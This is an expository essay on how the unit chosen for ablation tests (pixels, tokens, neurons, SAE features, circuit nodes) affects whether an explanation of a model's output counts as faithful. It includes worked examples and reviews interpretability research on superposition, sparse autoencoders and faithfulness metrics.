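# How the choice of intervention unit affects whether an explanation counts as faithful

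## Intervention units and tests of faithfulness

Machine-learning models screen loan applications, label photographs and write text, but their behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set during training, so in most cases nobody can work out from the program why a particular input led to a particular output. Researchers have therefore developed methods for explaining single outputs. An explanation may be a heat map over a photograph, highlighted words in a film review, a short list of reasons for refusing a loan, or a diagram of the network components that produced the output. In each case, it is a claim that certain parts of the input or the network caused the output and that the other parts mattered less.

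Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what made the model produce its output. The usual definition goes back to *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which separates faithfulness from plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is to a person. In the paper's example, a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will trust an account that has nothing to do with how the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this may be the worst case.

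People therefore cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) points out that comparison with human annotations fails for a similar reason. Suppose a network labels a photograph "car" partly because the photograph shows a road. A heat map that marks the road is then correct, but it scores lower when compared with a box that a human annotator drew around the car. Checking whether people make better decisions with the explanation does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random nouns and verbs when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Although every highlight would be false, users would make better decisions because they would learn when to distrust the model.

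### Testing by intervention

We can test an explanation by changing something and observing the model's output. If a heat map marks the goldfish as the reason for the label "goldfish", then covering the goldfish should lower the model's score for that label. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, trace the idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that differ in only one respect and attributes any difference in the result to it. They count 26 explanation methods that work by simulating the removal of parts of the input, so the same reasoning is used both to produce explanations and to check them.

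An intervention of this kind gives better evidence than a correlation, as Mueller (2024) notes in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* before discussing the weaknesses of interventions. A word may appear in most of the reviews that a model rates as positive without the model using it. Deleting the word and rerunning the model would show whether the model uses it. When an intervention removes a part's contribution by replacing its value, researchers call it ablation. They mostly use the term for the inside of networks, but it applies equally well to inputs.

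The intervention unit is the smallest part of an input or network that a test changes as a whole. Granularity is how finely the tester divides the input or network into these units.

In an image, the smallest unit is the pixel, such as one orange dot on a goldfish's flank. A superpixel is a group of adjacent pixels of similar colour that a test treats as one unit, such as a patch of orange scales. An object is a whole thing, such as the fish or its bowl.

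Text can also be divided into units of different sizes. Language models take in text as tokens, which are often fragments of words, so "unforgettable" might be split into "un", "forget" and "table". The next larger unit is the word, followed by the sentence, such as "The ending was unforgettable."

A concept is a property that a person would name, such as a loan applicant's age. It may be spread over many words or pixels, and it doesn't fit into either hierarchy of units. A birth year, a graduation date and the word "retired" can each indicate the applicant's age, so a test that intervenes on the concept has to change all of them consistently.

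The smallest unit in common use inside a network is the neuron, a single number that the network computes on the way to its output. One neuron might take high values whenever the text is in French. An attention head moves information between positions in a text, such as the name "Mary" from the start of a sentence to its end. An activation is the list of numbers at one stage of the computation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, and each direction it finds is called an SAE feature. In the small language model Pythia 70M, Mueller found an SAE feature that is active on increasing sequences of numbers.

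A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers consider responsible for a task. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-examines a much-studied example in which the task is to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The components are called nodes, and the connections that carry one component's output to another are called edges. A test can intervene on either. Replacing a node's output changes the input to every component that receives it, while replacing the value on one edge changes the input to only the component at the far end.

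### Three choices that researchers often run together

A sentence such as "removing the important features lowered the score" leaves three decisions unspecified. The first is the unit of the explanation, since a heat map may give one value to each pixel or one to each superpixel. The second is the unit removed in the test, which may differ from the explanation's unit. The third is the replacement value. Most networks cannot take an image with a hole in it, so the tester has to fill the removed part with zero, an average, noise, or a value from another input, for example.

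RISE, the method that Petsiuk and colleagues proposed for explaining image classifiers, scores and tests individual pixels but probes the model with larger patches. The method repeatedly dims random areas of an image and gives each pixel an importance equal to the model's average score when that pixel stays visible. Petsiuk and colleagues create the dimmed areas by drawing small, coarse masks and enlarging them into smooth patches, because scattered changes to single pixels can make the model's score swing erratically. To check the finished map, they remove pixels in order of importance. They compare their maps on this test with those of LIME, a widely used method that fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. LIME assigns one value to each superpixel, so its maps do not rank the pixels within a superpixel.

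Their replacement values also differ between tests. When they delete pixels, they fill the gap with a constant colour rather than a blur, because a good classifier can reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings. When they restore pixels, they start from a blurred copy of the image, because on a plain canvas the network might classify a restored oval region as a balloon, whatever the region contains. The constant-colour gap and the oval on a plain canvas are both off-distribution input, which means an altered input or internal state unlike any that occurred in training. A drop in the score on such an input may be due more to the input's strangeness than to the loss of the deleted part.

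The problem recurs inside networks. Miller and colleagues explain that setting a component's output to zero, or adding random noise to the input's token embeddings (the numbers that stand for each token), can push a model far from its normal states. Replacing the output with its average over many inputs, or with its value on one other input, keeps the model closer to those states but removes only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. For example, an interchange intervention replaces an internal value with the value it takes on a different input. In Mueller's example, the original text is "The manager", which calls for "is", and the other text is "The managers", which calls for "are". Copying one component's value from the plural run into the singular run shows whether that component carries grammatical number. It shows almost nothing about whether the component also helps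 to recognise that the subject is a person, because that is true in both runs.

The choice of unit and the choice of replacement value can constrain each other. Zero is an arbitrary value for a neuron, but an SAE feature is zero whenever it is inactive. Mueller therefore treats zero as a defensible replacement for SAE features but generally not for other units.

Existing frameworks give the unit less attention than the replacement value. Covert and colleagues sort 26 methods by how they remove features, which model behaviour they measure and how they summarise the effects. All three criteria presuppose a list of features, but the scheme doesn't cover how to choose them. In a later survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list the unit separately from the replacement value on their reporting checklist. They warn that importance scores over pixels, superpixels,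 tokens and words are "not directly comparable unless the grouping map is stated". For large language models, they leave open whether the meaningful unit is a token, part of a token, a longer span or a whole document. For circuits, Miller and colleagues list granularity as one of six choices that define a test, alongside the replacement value and whether to cut nodes or edges. They set out the choices made in seven earlier studies, and no two studies made the same set of choices.

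### The standard scores

Four scores recur in most work on faithfulness. Write f(x) for the model's score on input x, usually the probability of the class it predicted, and R for the set of parts that the explanation names. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, use two formulas:

comprehensiveness(R) = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency(R) = f(x) − f(R alone)

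Comprehensiveness is high when removing the parts named by an explanation sharply lowers the model's confidence in its output. A negative value means that the model became more confident without those parts. The name "sufficiency" misleads many first-time readers, because a value near zero is good. It means that the named parts alone keep the output nearly unchanged.

Many methods rank all the tokens without selecting a specific set, so DeYoung and colleagues also average each score over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the ranking. In their 2019 results for a model that checks factual claims against source texts, LIME's ranking had a comprehensiveness of 0.212 and a sufficiency of 0.014, compared with 0.034 and 0.122 for a random ranking.

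Highlighting a phrase can mean that the prediction depends on it, which comprehensiveness tests, or that the phrase is enough to support the prediction, which sufficiency tests. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the two scores can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that because faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, it can only be judged against a definite claim.

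Insertion and deletion scores, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced, apply to a complete ranking. The tester changes units one after another in order of claimed importance, records the model's score after each step, and takes the area under the resulting curve. With S steps, that area is roughly an average:

deletion = (1/S) · Σ f(x with its top s units replaced), for s = 1, …, S

insertion = (1/S) · Σ f(x with all but its top s units replaced), for s = 1, …, S

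A low deletion score and a high insertion score count as good. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) defines each score with its own replacement function and lets the stopping point, S, vary. Most studies change every pixel, but some stop after 3.6, 30 or 50 per cent.

The four formulas do not specify the intervention unit. R may be a set of tokens or sentences, and a "step" may be one pixel or one object.

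### A worked example

A model with five inputs is enough to show why that matters. Let its score be

f = 4·max(a, b) + 3c + 5p − 5q

and let all five inputs equal 1, so that the score is 4 + 3 + 5 − 5 = 7. Removing an input sets it to 0. To make it concrete, take the score as a rating of a loan application. Inputs a and b are two sentences that each mention the applicant's steady job, which the model counts once however often it comes up. Input c is a clean repayment record, p is a large salary, and q is a debt that weighs exactly as much as the salary.

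| Removed | Score afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7 | 0 |
| b | 7 | 0 |
| c | 4 | −3 |
| p | 2 | −5 |
| q | 12 | +5 |
| a and b together | 3 | −4 |
| p and q together | 7 | 0 |

One explanation attributes the rating to the salary and the repayment record (p and c) and treats the job as irrelevant. Another attributes it to the job and the repayment record (a, b and c) and treats the applicant's finances (salary and debt taken together) as irrelevant.

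A test that removes one input at a time supports the salary explanation, because the two inputs that explanation names produce the largest drops and removing any single sentence about the job has no effect. A test that removes all the job information or all the finances together supports the job explanation, because removing the job causes a 4-point drop, removing the repayment record causes a 3-point drop, and removing the finances causes none.

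The ranking on the standard scores reverses in the same way. With single inputs as units, the salary explanation has a comprehensiveness of 7 − (−1) = 8 and a sufficiency of 7 − 8 = −1, while the job explanation has 7 and 0. The salary explanation is therefore better on both scores. It even appears better than perfect, because removing the inputs it names lowers the rating by more than its full value, and keeping only those inputs raises the rating above the original. With the job, the repayment record and the finances as units, the tester can no longer change the salary without changing the debt. The salary explanation then falls to a comprehensiveness of 3 and a sufficiency of 4, whether the tester widens "salary" to "finances" or drops it, while the job explanation still has 7 and 0.

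Two features of the formula cause the reversal. The first is redundancy, since a and b have the same effect on the score and either can compensate for the loss of the other. Philosophers of causation call this overdetermination, and Mueller argues that tests which remove one thing at a time will systematically miss such causes. Redundancy also allows an explanation to do well on sufficiency but poorly on comprehensiveness. An explanation that names only a and c has a perfect sufficiency of 0 but a comprehensiveness of just 3, because b still keeps the score up after a is removed.

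*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes redundancy in circuits as an OR gate, where any one of several inputs is enough to produce the effect. The paper shows that tests that remove parts from a working model recover such gates only partly or not at all, whereas tests that restore parts to a disrupted model recover them in full. In the example, if every input starts at 0, restoring a alone raises the score by 4, and so does restoring b alone. However, restoration misses points where several inputs are all necessary, because restoring only one of them has no effect. Chen and colleagues did find OR gates in the language models they examined, where the gates typically link backup paths for the same function.

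The other cause is cancellation. Salary and debt each have a large effect, but the two effects sum to zero. Whether an explanation fails in this case depends on its form. A list of signed scores, +5 for salary (p) and −5 for debt (q), correctly predicts the effect of removing either feature or both. An explanation that names salary but omits debt fails, as does a ranking if the tester removes features from the top down and reaches salary early and debt last.

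Signed scores cannot describe the redundant pair accurately. Restoring a or b alone adds 4, so each would need a score of 4. The two scores would then predict a gain of 8 for restoring both, but the true gain is 4. The error comes from assuming that different parts of the input contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg identified this assumption behind tests that erase highlighted words, but did not endorse it. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that, for certain functions in which features act jointly, any set of scores for single features must misstate the effect of inserting some subsets. In the paper's calculations, the smallest achievable total error grew roughly exponentially with the number of features. Scores for groups of features can reduce the error to zero if the groups match the way the features combine.

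That proviso matters because coarser units are not automatically better. Suppose the tester had paired a with p and b with q. Removing a and p together lowers the score by 5 points, and removing b and q raises it by 5. These results match those for the salary and the debt alone, so both the redundancy and the cancellation stay hidden. Testing every combination would expose them, and five inputs require only 31 tests. But a 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels and 2 to the power of 50,176 possible subsets, so in practice somebody has to choose the groups beforehand.

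Changing the replacement value can alter a test's verdict, just as changing the unit can. Suppose removing a feature meant replacing it with its average, and the average applicant had a salary value of 0.9 and a debt value of 0.1. Removing both together would then raise the score from 7 to 11, and the finances would no longer look irrelevant. If two tests differ in both unit and replacement value, comparing them cannot show which difference changed the verdict.

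The arithmetic behind each of these verdicts is correct. We know the full formula, and both explanations match what happens under one way of dividing the input, but the formula does not determine which explanation is faithful. For a real network we have no such formula and must rely mostly on test results. It therefore matters whether verdicts on real explanations also reverse when the unit changes and, if they do, what could make one unit the right one.

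## The view that the network supplies its own units

The loan formula did not determine which explanation was faithful because it relates inputs to a rating without describing any steps in between. A network does have such steps, and two networks can compute the formula exactly using different ones. One might subtract the debt from the salary early on, keep the difference as a single internal number and later multiply it by 5. The other might carry salary and debt separately to the last stage, where it adds 5 points for the salary and takes off 5 for the debt. No test that changes only the inputs can distinguish the two networks. But "the applicant's finances balanced out to zero" describes a step in the first network, while "the salary added 5 points and the debt removed them" describes what happens in the second.

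Many researchers who study the internals of networks therefore hold that a network supplies its own units. Faithfulness concerns what made the model produce its output, which includes the quantities the network computes along the way, whether or not anyone has found them. On this view, an explanation is faithful only if it names those quantities, and a test is valid only if it intervenes on them. The verdicts in the loan example would then have reversed because, for each network, at least one of the tests used the wrong units.

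Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) claimed in *Zoom In* that "features are the fundamental unit of neural networks". They modelled this on the biologist Theodor Schwann's claim of 1839 that the cell is the unit of living things. A feature here is a property of the input that the network detects, such as a curve or a dog's snout. Each feature corresponds to a direction, a fixed mixture of the neurons at one stage of the network, such as 0.8 of one neuron and 0.6 of another. They also claimed that weights, the numbers set during training, connect features into circuits, and that analogous features and circuits form in different models. They called all three claims speculative, and noted that another of Schwann's claims, that cells form much as crystals do, turned out to be badly wrong.

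### Why neurons were the first candidate

The simplest mixture is a single neuron, and there is a reason to expect networks to use it. At many stages, a network applies the same simple function to each number separately, for instance by replacing every negative number with zero. As Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain in *Toy Models of Superposition*, without such a function an engineer could scramble all the numbers at one stage with a linear transformation, undo the scrambling in the next stage's weights, and leave the network's outputs unchanged, so the individual numbers would have no special status. The function prevents this, because scrambling the numbers first would change its results. Elhage and colleagues say that a stage with such a function has a privileged basis, and they typically reserve the word "neuron" for these stages.

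Some neurons behave like clean units. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, Olah and colleagues studied a family of neurons that respond to curves. The images they generated to activate one of these neurons as strongly as possible showed curves. When they rotated a photograph that activated one neuron, that neuron's activity faded and the neuron for the next orientation became active. They also set weights by hand to follow the algorithm they had inferred from the network, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

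The same network contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues found that it responds to whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than to a subtle property that the three share. Such a neuron, called polysemantic, is a poor intervention unit because ablating it removes information about cats and cars together. Connections are even harder to interpret. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations. Researchers quoted in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) had already concluded from such cases that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units". The problem is worse in language models than in image classifiers. Elhage and colleagues wrote that neurons with a single clear meaning seemed to be rare in language models.

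### Superposition

Elhage and colleagues attribute polysemantic neurons to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. A layer with n neurons can have only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. The layer can therefore represent more than n features, but they interfere with one another, so when one is active, others appear slightly active too. This interference does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because sparse features rarely occur together.

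To test whether training produces this arrangement, they trained tiny networks to compress five artificial features of unequal importance into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four of them, as two pairs of opposites. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

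Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is active at strength 1, its neighbour appears active at cos 72°, or about 0.31, which is small enough for the network to filter out. But if the first of the two neurons lines up with one of the features, the five features contribute to its value in the proportions 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, so ablating that neuron by setting it to zero disturbs all five.

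Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks noisily simulate much larger ones in which every feature would have its own neuron. They therefore define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admit that this definition is slightly circular. They also consider it very unclear how much of their toy-model results would apply to real networks. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some meaningful features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. Ablating one direction would remove only part of such a feature.

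### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features overlap in the neurons, somebody has to separate them again. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that researchers train for this purpose on activations collected from the model. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, a paper that first circulated in 2024, describe a typical design. Let x be an activation of d numbers. The encoder converts it into a longer list, the sparse code f, which has one entry per feature:

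f = ReLU(W_E(x − b_D) + b_E)

W_E is a table of weights, b_D and b_E are constant offsets, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. For Pythia 70M, Marks and colleagues made f 64 times as long as x. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the code:

x̂ = W_D f + b_D

Each column of W_D is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of f gives the strength at which that feature is active. Training adjusts the weights and offsets to minimise

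loss = ‖x̂ − x‖₂ + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the distance between the rebuilt activation and the original. The second adds up the entries of f, so every active feature adds to the loss, and λ (0.1 in this case) sets how much. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild x from thousands of features at once, and none of them would need to mean anything. Marks and colleagues also fix the length of every direction at 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the entries of f and lengthening the directions to match.

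Training uses no labels. People work out afterwards what a feature means, using the texts that activate it most and the tokens whose probabilities change when they ablate it.

The rebuilt activation never quite equals the original. Writing v₁, v₂ and so on for the directions, and ε for the error left over, the full equation is

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b_D + ε

Marks and colleagues (2024) put the error at 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in the activations. A small share of the variance can still strongly affect the model's behaviour. At one stage of Pythia 70M, their autoencoder captured 96 per cent of the variance, yet replacing the real activation with its reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 0.58. This increase means that the probability the model gives to the correct next token fell by about 44 per cent, on a geometric average.

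For this reason, Marks and colleagues keep the error ε when they ablate a feature. They write the activation as the sum above, change one entry of f, leave everything else as it was, and run the rest of the model. Setting fᵢ to zero subtracts fᵢvᵢ from the activation. Until they change an entry, the sum equals x exactly, so the model behaves as usual. If they discarded ε, the output would shift before they had ablated anything.

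### Features and neurons compared

Marks and colleagues made the first full case for features as the units of circuits. They studied how the language models Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B make verbs agree with their subjects. Their inputs came in pairs, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and they measured how strongly the model preferred one verb form to the other. For each feature, they estimated the effect of an interchange intervention between the two inputs. Running the model once per feature would have taken too long, so they used gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as a value changes. They also treated each error term as a node, and kept every node whose estimated effect exceeded a threshold. Then they repeated the procedure with neurons in place of features.

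Raters found the features easier to understand than neurons. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave randomly chosen features in Pythia 70M an average interpretability score of 52.8, compared with 32.6 for randomly chosen neurons. Features with large effects on verb agreement averaged 62.3, compared with 30.2 for the corresponding neurons. The raters were machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, all from one Slack channel, and Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this choice of raters influenced the results.

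To test the circuits, they replaced every node outside a circuit with its average value and computed

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the model's preference for the correct verb form, C is the circuit, M is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with every node replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone preserves the full preference, so the ratio is a rescaled measure of sufficiency. Feature circuits passed 0.5 with about 100 nodes in Pythia and about 500 in Gemma, while neuron circuits needed around 1,500 and 50,000. Features also did better in the reverse test. Ablating a few nodes of a feature circuit destroyed the model's performance, while it took hundreds of neurons to do so in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

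The error terms make these figures look better than they are. A single error node contains everything the autoencoder missed at one position, so it has as many dimensions as the activation itself. Marks and colleagues accept that counting it as one node is unfair to neurons. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream (the running total to which every component adds its output) severely disrupted the model and lowered the best score any circuit could reach, so the labelled features did not carry the whole computation. The circuits they annotated by hand, with 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, each had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

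The neurons in the comparison were also a weak baseline. Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any single number in an activation, including numbers at stages with no privileged basis, which Elhage and colleagues would not usually call neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) revisit verb agreement with a different choice of neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Each block of a language model contains a component called an MLP, which expands its input into a longer list of numbers, applies a non-linear function to them and compresses the result. Earlier comparisons had used the compressed output. Arora and colleagues used the longer list instead, and this change alone made the circuits in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller. When they also used a better method of estimating effects, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on both tests,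 which made neuron circuits about as small as those built from SAE features.

Arora and colleagues add that neurons leave no error term, because they are the model's own activations rather than an approximation of them. Their result supports the view that networks have their own units, but it weakens the claim that only an autoencoder can find them. It does not show that each neuron has a single meaning. A small circuit can consist of polysemantic neurons, and ablating them only on verb agreement would not reveal their other roles.

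### Networks trained to have readable units

Another response is to train networks whose units are easier to find. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI worry that circuits built from SAE features may reflect the chosen abstractions as well as the model's true mechanisms. They trained small language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Having so few connections per neuron discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

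They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well, with every other node fixed at its average. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same prediction loss. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has occurred, another registers whether it was single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. Ablating only the circuits' nodes severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

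*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies this idea to single weights. It argues that researchers can interpret the weights of such models directly, without an autoencoder or any other learned decomposition. They would then not have to ask whether a decomposition reflects the model's computation or only the decomposition's training objective.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than ordinary models of similar ability, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. On more complex tasks, concepts were still spread across several nodes that also had other functions.

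Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, choose the units before training. They argue that an SAE feature may help to reconstruct an activation without being a causal unit in the computation. Their model, Steerling-8B, has a layer just before its output stage that uses concepts from a library of more than 33,000, which they compiled from millions of documents. Each concept adds a definite amount to the score of every possible next token, and these amounts add up exactly. Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of comparable open models trained with 2 to 16 times more computing power, so this approach uses computing power far more efficiently than sparse weights do.

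Even though the addition is exact, the model still needs an unlabelled channel for information that no named concept captures, and part of each prediction passes through it. The addition also covers only the final step, after an ordinary network has computed the concepts. And since people compiled the library, these units belong to the network only in the sense that training built them in.

### What the view predicts

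If a network has units of its own, independent searches should find the same ones. Two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points should learn the same features, though perhaps in a different order. Olah and colleagues make the stronger claim that similar features form in different models, and they report curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully. Marks and colleagues found similar mechanisms for verb agreement in Pythia and Gemma. Both models have features that detect the subject's number and others that mark the boundaries of an intervening clause, although Gemma also has features that track number through a whole noun phrase. This similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same researchers labelled both circuits and knew from the first what to expect in the second.

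Interventions on the units should also have the effects that their labels imply. Marks and colleagues tested this with a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the answer perfectly. They inspected the 67 features in the Pythia classifier's circuit, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession (most concerned gender), and set those to zero. They then measured how often the classifier's answers matched the person's profession and gender on a balanced set of biographies, where chance is 50 per cent.

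| Pythia 70M classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| 55 features removed on the basis of their labels | 88.5% | 54.0% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen by their measured effect on gender | 75.5% | 73.2% |

The labels were good enough to guide a repair, even though the features were chosen without the balanced data. In Gemma, the same procedure lowered accuracy on gender to 51.5 per cent but raised accuracy on profession only from 67.7 to 76.0 per cent. Retraining the final classification step, still on the biased data, then raised accuracy on profession to 95.0 per cent. Removing the features had therefore damaged something the classifier needed for profession, which nobody had expected from the labels.

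Gao and colleagues also predicted failures that nobody had yet observed. One of their sparse models determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and cause the model to close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The complete model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A circuit that only summarized the test sentences would probably not have yielded that prediction.

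Arora and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the first prediction. In the same model and on the same task, neurons and SAE features both yield small circuits that pass the same tests. The two may describe one mechanism if each feature amounts to a few neurons. Researchers could check this by ablating a feature and seeing which neurons' effects disappear. If neurons and features divide the computation differently, passing an ablation test cannot be enough to identify the network's own units.

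## The view that the explanation's claim fixes the unit

Neurons and SAE features yield equally good circuits, which is a problem only if a network has one correct set of units. We can also read the two circuits as separate claims about the same network, one about what certain neurons contribute and the other about what certain directions contribute. Each claim then needs a test on the parts it describes, and either can be true even if the network's computation isn't divided into those parts.

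On this view, the claim an explanation makes determines the unit that the test should change. To check a claim that a county voted for the governor, we add up the county's votes. A precinct that voted the other way does not refute the claim, which is about the county as a whole. Likewise, if an explanation attributes a negative rating to one sentence of a review, the test should change that sentence, because deleting single words would test a different claim.

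### Why faithfulness needs a claim

Shanklin and colleagues supply the main argument, starting from their point that nobody can judge accuracy without a definite claim. The usual forms of explanation do not provide one. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency already test two different readings of a highlight. A list of importance values may be a prediction of how far the score will fall when each feature changes, a ranking of the features, or only a selection of the top few. The general requirement that an explanation accurately reflect the model's behaviour does not determine which reading is correct. Shanklin and colleagues therefore call faithfulness a common but incompletely specified relation between a model and an explanation, and they look to the explanation's purpose and use to specify the rest. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*,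 had already called the requirement "vague and incomplete".

To show exactly which choices remain open, Shanklin and colleagues write many tests of faithfulness as one formula, which they call the faithfulness functional. In the notation used so far, with e for the explanation, it is

Faith(e) = 𝒜[ℓ(ω)], with ω drawn from ν

The distribution ν determines which comparisons the tester makes. Each comparison ω pairs the original input x with an altered input x′. The rule ℓ turns the model's scores on x and x′ into an assessment, which is higher when the result favours the explanation. The rule 𝒜 combines the assessments into one number. Four known tests define these parts as follows.

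| Test | Altered input x′ | Assessment | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | x without the named parts | f(x) − f(x′) | None (one comparison) |
| Sufficiency | The named parts alone | f(x′) − f(x) | None (one comparison) |
| Explanation infidelity | x after a random change | Minus the squared gap between the predicted and actual fall in score | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | x with a random set of features replaced | The actual fall in score, paired with the sum of the set's importance values | Correlation |

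Sufficiency's sign is reversed so that higher is better in every row. Infidelity treats importance values as predictions. In the loan example, a value of 5 for the salary predicts that removing the salary will lower the rating by 5. The rating does fall by 5, so the gap is zero, which is the best possible result.

Shanklin and colleagues rebuild eight tests in this way, and each rebuilt version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. They argue from this result that the tests they rebuilt disagree because they define different quantities, so more careful measurement would not remove the disagreement. They are replying to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which describes the tests as proxies for a decision process that nobody can observe directly. If the tests were all proxies for one quantity, better measurement should bring their results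 together, but the paper adds that they may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

They also deny that the tests express rival ideas of faithfulness, because every test applies the same standard, the model's scores on the original and altered inputs. This part of the argument is weaker, because the formula admits only tests that rely on those scores and so partly guarantees the agreement. Someone who believes that a network has its own units would hold that an explanation is accurate only if the network's internal computation runs through the things the explanation names. Shanklin and colleagues themselves give this as an example of a rival conception and limit their conclusion to tests of highlights and importance values.

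### How two tests can rank explanations in opposite orders

Shanklin and colleagues call two tests rank-non-equivalent if, for some model score and input, the tests rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a model with four features that scores 20 when all four are present. Restoring a feature never lowers the score, so features can't cancel each other out as salary and debt do.

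| Features named | Score with only these | Score without these | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 7 | 5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 1 | 14 | 19 |

Both tests give correct results. Features 2 and 3 do better on sufficiency because they support more of the score on their own, and features 3 and 4 do better on comprehensiveness because the score depends more on them.

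A third explanation in the same example gives the four features the values 12, 3, 2 and 1. These are exactly the falls in score when the tester removes each feature by itself, so its infidelity is zero under single removals. But its top two features, 1 and 2, have a sufficiency of 19 and a comprehensiveness of 14, the worst of the three explanations on both measures. The tests use the same model, input and replacement values, but differ in the claim under test and in whether the tester changes one feature at a time or two together.

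The definition requires only one such case for each pair of tests, and Shanklin and colleagues constructed theirs by hand. Their proof therefore shows that reversals are possible, but not how common they are in trained models.

### Where the unit enters

The formula has no separate term for the unit. Shanklin and colleagues assume that the input is already divided into numbered features. In one of the tests they rebuild, the features are image regions of 9 by 9 pixels, and in their case study of credit-denial notices, they are groups of related entries. The paper does not list this division among the choices that need justifying, but its argument extends easily to the unit, because the division determines which comparisons ν can select from.

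The loan model has five inputs, so a tester can remove 31 different sets of them. If the units are the job, the repayment record and the finances, the tester can remove only 7 of those sets, and none of the 7 includes the salary without the debt. No choice of ν, ℓ or 𝒜 changes this, so a test with these units can neither support nor refute a claim about the salary alone.

A finer division allows the comparisons needed to test a coarser claim, but the tester still has to make them. Someone who removes one sentence at a time will never learn what the job contributes to the rating, because that requires removing both sentences together. Testing a claim therefore requires units fine enough to isolate its subject and comparisons that change the whole subject at once.

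Under this rule, the verdicts on the two explanations of the loan rating no longer reverse, because each verdict applies to a particular claim. One explanation attributes the rating to the salary and treats the job as irrelevant. Its claim about the salary is correct, because removing only the salary lowers the rating by 5. Its claim about the job is wrong if "the job" means all the information about it in the application, because removing both sentences about it lowers the rating by 4. That claim would be correct only if it were about either sentence alone. The other explanation correctly treats the finances, taken together, as irrelevant.

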